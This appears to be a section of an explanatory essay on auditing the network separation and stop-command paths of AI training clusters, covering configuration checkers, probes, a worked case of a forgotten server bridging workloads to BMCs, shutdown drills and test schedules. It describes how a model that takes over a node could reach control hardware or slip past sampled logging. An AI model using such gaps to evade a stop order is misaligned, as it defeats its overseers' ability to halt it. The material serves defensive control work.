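On Stanford University's backbone network, the researchers' software took under ten minutes to find all the forwarding loops, in which packets circle without arriving. It took 13 seconds to check whether one subnet could reach another.

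Batfish, which Fogel and colleagues described in 2015, calculates the forwarding tables that routers would build from their configuration files, so an engineer can test a change before making it or check what would happen if a link failed. The researchers found many mistakes in the configurations of two large university networks, and the operators confirmed most of them.

Microsoft has used a tool called SecGuru to check filters in its Azure data centres since 2013. *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman and colleagues, 2019) describes SecGuru and a newer tool that checks forwarding tables. The newer tool works out from the network's design what each device's table should contain, then checks the devices separately, many at a time, without building one model of the whole network. This suits a large AI cluster, where thousands of racks follow the same plan.

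All three methods depend on a complete list of equipment and on accurate input files or tables. They miss a server that forwards packets between two networks unless someone has added it to the model. They also miss the link inside a server between its main system and its BMC. InfiniBand partitions need a separate check because their keys don't appear in ordinary routing tables.

### Probing the live network

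The auditor sends a probe, a test packet that should fail to arrive, from a machine in one zone to a machine in another and looks for a reply. The most useful place to send it from is an ordinary GPU node with full administrator rights, because a model's code would have that access after taking over a node.

If 2,048 nodes each tested five ports on all 2,048 BMCs at ten probes a second, the test would take about 17 minutes. Testing all 65,535 TCP ports at 1,000 probes a second per node would take about 37 hours. If the filters failed during this longer test, each BMC could receive about 1,000 packets a second, enough to risk the kind of lock-up that stopped the pumps at Browns Ferry. It is safer to test the important ports from every node and the full range from a few.

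A probe that gets no reply may still have reached the BMC network, because the reply can get lost or, if the probe's source address was forged, go to a different address. A listening device on the BMC network can record the probes that arrive. The auditor should also test the connections that are supposed to work, because a broken probing tool gives the same result as perfect separation.

OpenAI has its strongest models continuously attempt to escape, which is a more inventive kind of probing. This tests whether a model can escape, but not whether a stop order can reach the cluster.

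### Five zones and a forgotten server

The address plan described earlier has four blocks, and staff consoles make a fifth zone. The auditor checks each direction of traffic between two zones separately, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs to check. The operator allows traffic for four of them, along with replies, and refuses the rest.

| From | To workloads | To BMCs | To control agents | To control servers | To staff consoles |
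|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workloads | – | No | No | No | No |
| BMCs | No | – | No | No | No |
| Control agents | No | No | – | Alerts and logs | No |
| Control servers | No | Power commands | Pause commands | – | No |
| Staff consoles | No | No | No | Staff orders | – |

The auditor loads the configurations of every switch, router and filter into a checking tool, which calculates that the four allowed pairs are open and the other 16 are closed, as the operator intended.

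But the cluster also has an old server that staff once used to install software on the nodes. It has one port on the workload network and another on the BMC network. It forwards packets from one to the other and replaces their source address with its own. A newer server took over its job two years ago, and nobody unplugged the old one. In the switch configurations, it appears as two ordinary machines in different zones, so they don't reveal that it connects the two networks.

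Node 1,500 still has an old setting that sends packets for the BMC block to this server. When the auditor probes from node 1,500 to the BMC of node 1,501, at 10.10.5.221, a reply comes back, revealing a fifth open pair. The request appeared to come from the BMC's own subnet, so the BMC answered directly, and neither the request nor the reply passed through the filter.

A probe from a node without the old setting would have missed the problem, because its packets would have gone to the router and the filter would have dropped them. A thorough tester therefore sends packets through every other machine on the workload network, as an intruder would. Even this test misses the problem if the server doesn't forward packets, although an intruder who logged in to the server could still send commands to the BMCs.

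The auditor can find the server through the inventory in all of these cases. The BMC switches should list 2,049 hardware addresses, one for each BMC and one for the router, but they list 2,050. The auditor can trace the extra address to the old server and its second cable. The immediate fix is to unplug that cable and repeat the probe. The auditor should also ask how staff retire equipment, since the same process may have left other machines behind.

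None of these checks covers traffic inside a node. A workload can reach the control agent on its own node without sending a packet over the network, so the auditor has to examine the node's operating system separately.

### Traffic records and load tests

Switches can record which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. Several months of these records can reveal a connection that was closed on the day of the probe, such as one that staff open for maintenance every Sunday. The records can't rule out a connection that nobody used during those months.

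Many switches record only a sample of packets to reduce their workload. A switch that records one in 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of catching any part of a ten-packet exchange, which is long enough to send a BMC a command. Traffic across the control boundary is light enough to record in full. SC-7(15) also helps, because a single interface for administrators gives the auditor one place to look for their commands.

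A load test checks whether orders still arrive on time when the cluster is busy. Staff run a large training job, write checkpoints and start many sandboxes at the same time, then send a harmless test order to every node. A trial on a small cluster can miss faults, as it did with OpenAI's monitoring service in 2024, so the test has to run on the full cluster.

If all 2,048 orders arrive in time, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate under that load is below about 0.15 percent. The figure comes from a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of successful trials. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which they would not be if a single overloaded switch delayed many orders together. The auditor learns more by repeating the test under different loads than by sending more orders under the same one.

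### Cutting the main network

A drill is the most direct test of a stop command, and few other tests would reveal a dependency that nobody had written down. A small one might use 32 nodes:

1. Staff run a job on the nodes that they can afford to lose, together with a test program that has administrator rights and tries to disable the control agents.
2. They disconnect the nodes from the in-band and training networks, and cut the control servers off from the company's shared name, login and time services.
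3. A member of staff on call, who doesn't know the time of the drill in advance, receives an alert and orders the nodes to stop.
4. The auditor records when the order left the console, when each BMC confirmed it, and when each node's electricity use fell.
5. Staff restore everything and repeat the drill with one control switch off.

The auditor, not the operator, should choose the nodes. The results should give the human delay and the network delay separately, because a slow response to the alert needs a different remedy from a slow path to the BMC. If the operator has promised a stop within two minutes of an order, one node that takes three minutes is a failure, even if the average is ten seconds.

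Staff who cut a network on purpose may lock themselves out, as Facebook's did by accident. A timer that reconnects the main network after 15 minutes limits the damage, provided it works without a command from outside. A small drill costs little. If each GPU loses 1.5 hours of work and sits idle for an hour, a drill on 32 nodes with eight GPUs each wastes 640 GPU-hours, or about $1,280 at the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour.

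A successful small drill doesn't show that the control servers could stop all 2,048 nodes at once. The operator can test a full stop when the cluster is due to shut down for maintenance anyway.

### How often to test

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is a useful benchmark because it has a specific rule for testing separation. A company that uses network separation to protect card data must test it at least once a year and after any change to it. Service providers must test every six months. The tester must be independent of the people who run the network but can work for the same company.

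If a fault appears at a random time between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The first two rows of the table apply this to PCI DSS, and the rest are suggestions for an AI cluster.

| Test | Interval | Average time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, most companies | 12 months | 6 months |
| PCI DSS, service providers | 6 months | 3 months |
| Configuration check | 1 day | 12 hours |
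| Probes on important ports | 1 week | 3.5 days |
| Electronic inventory | 1 week | 3.5 days |
| Full walk along the racks | 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Load test and drill | 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks |

A yearly test is too infrequent for a cluster whose staff replace parts and change software every week. Testing after every change helps, but only with changes that staff know about, so a forgotten server would not trigger a test. Guo and Tomlinson make a related criticism of audits that rely on snapshots. They propose "verification-by-design", in which builders include testing and monitoring from the start and the data centre continuously reports whether it meets its requirements.

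If continuous testing uses one machine with a port in every zone, that machine creates a bridge between zones, which the tests are meant to detect. It is safer to put a separate prober in each zone and have each one send its results out through that zone's permitted route.

### What an auditor may see

The operator has good reason to keep the full configurations, cable lists and failed tests secret, because they would help attackers. But an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust the people under examination. NIST's SA-11(3), a control for checking developers' security tests, sensibly requires that the independent reviewer either receive enough information to do the work or have the authority to obtain it.

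An auditor of a control network needs the complete configurations, access to the buildings, and the right to choose which nodes to probe and when to hold a drill. The auditor doesn't need to see model weights, training data or the keys that sign commands. Auditors can read the configurations on the operator's premises, using computers that stay there. An auditor's own laptop shouldn't be connected to the control network, because it has almost certainly been on the internet.

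The operator can publish a useful account without revealing addresses or cable routes. It could give the requirement, the date, the number of pairs and nodes tested, the slowest stop, and the number of unresolved faults. It could also publish a hash of the configuration files, so a later auditor can confirm which version the earlier one examined.

Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the physical requirements. The task force lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification is even weaker for the path that carries a stop command, because the company loses money when a failed drill delays its training run. An outside auditor paid by the company has some of the same incentive to approve the path. Having the auditor report failures to someone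 other than the training run's managers would reduce that pressure.
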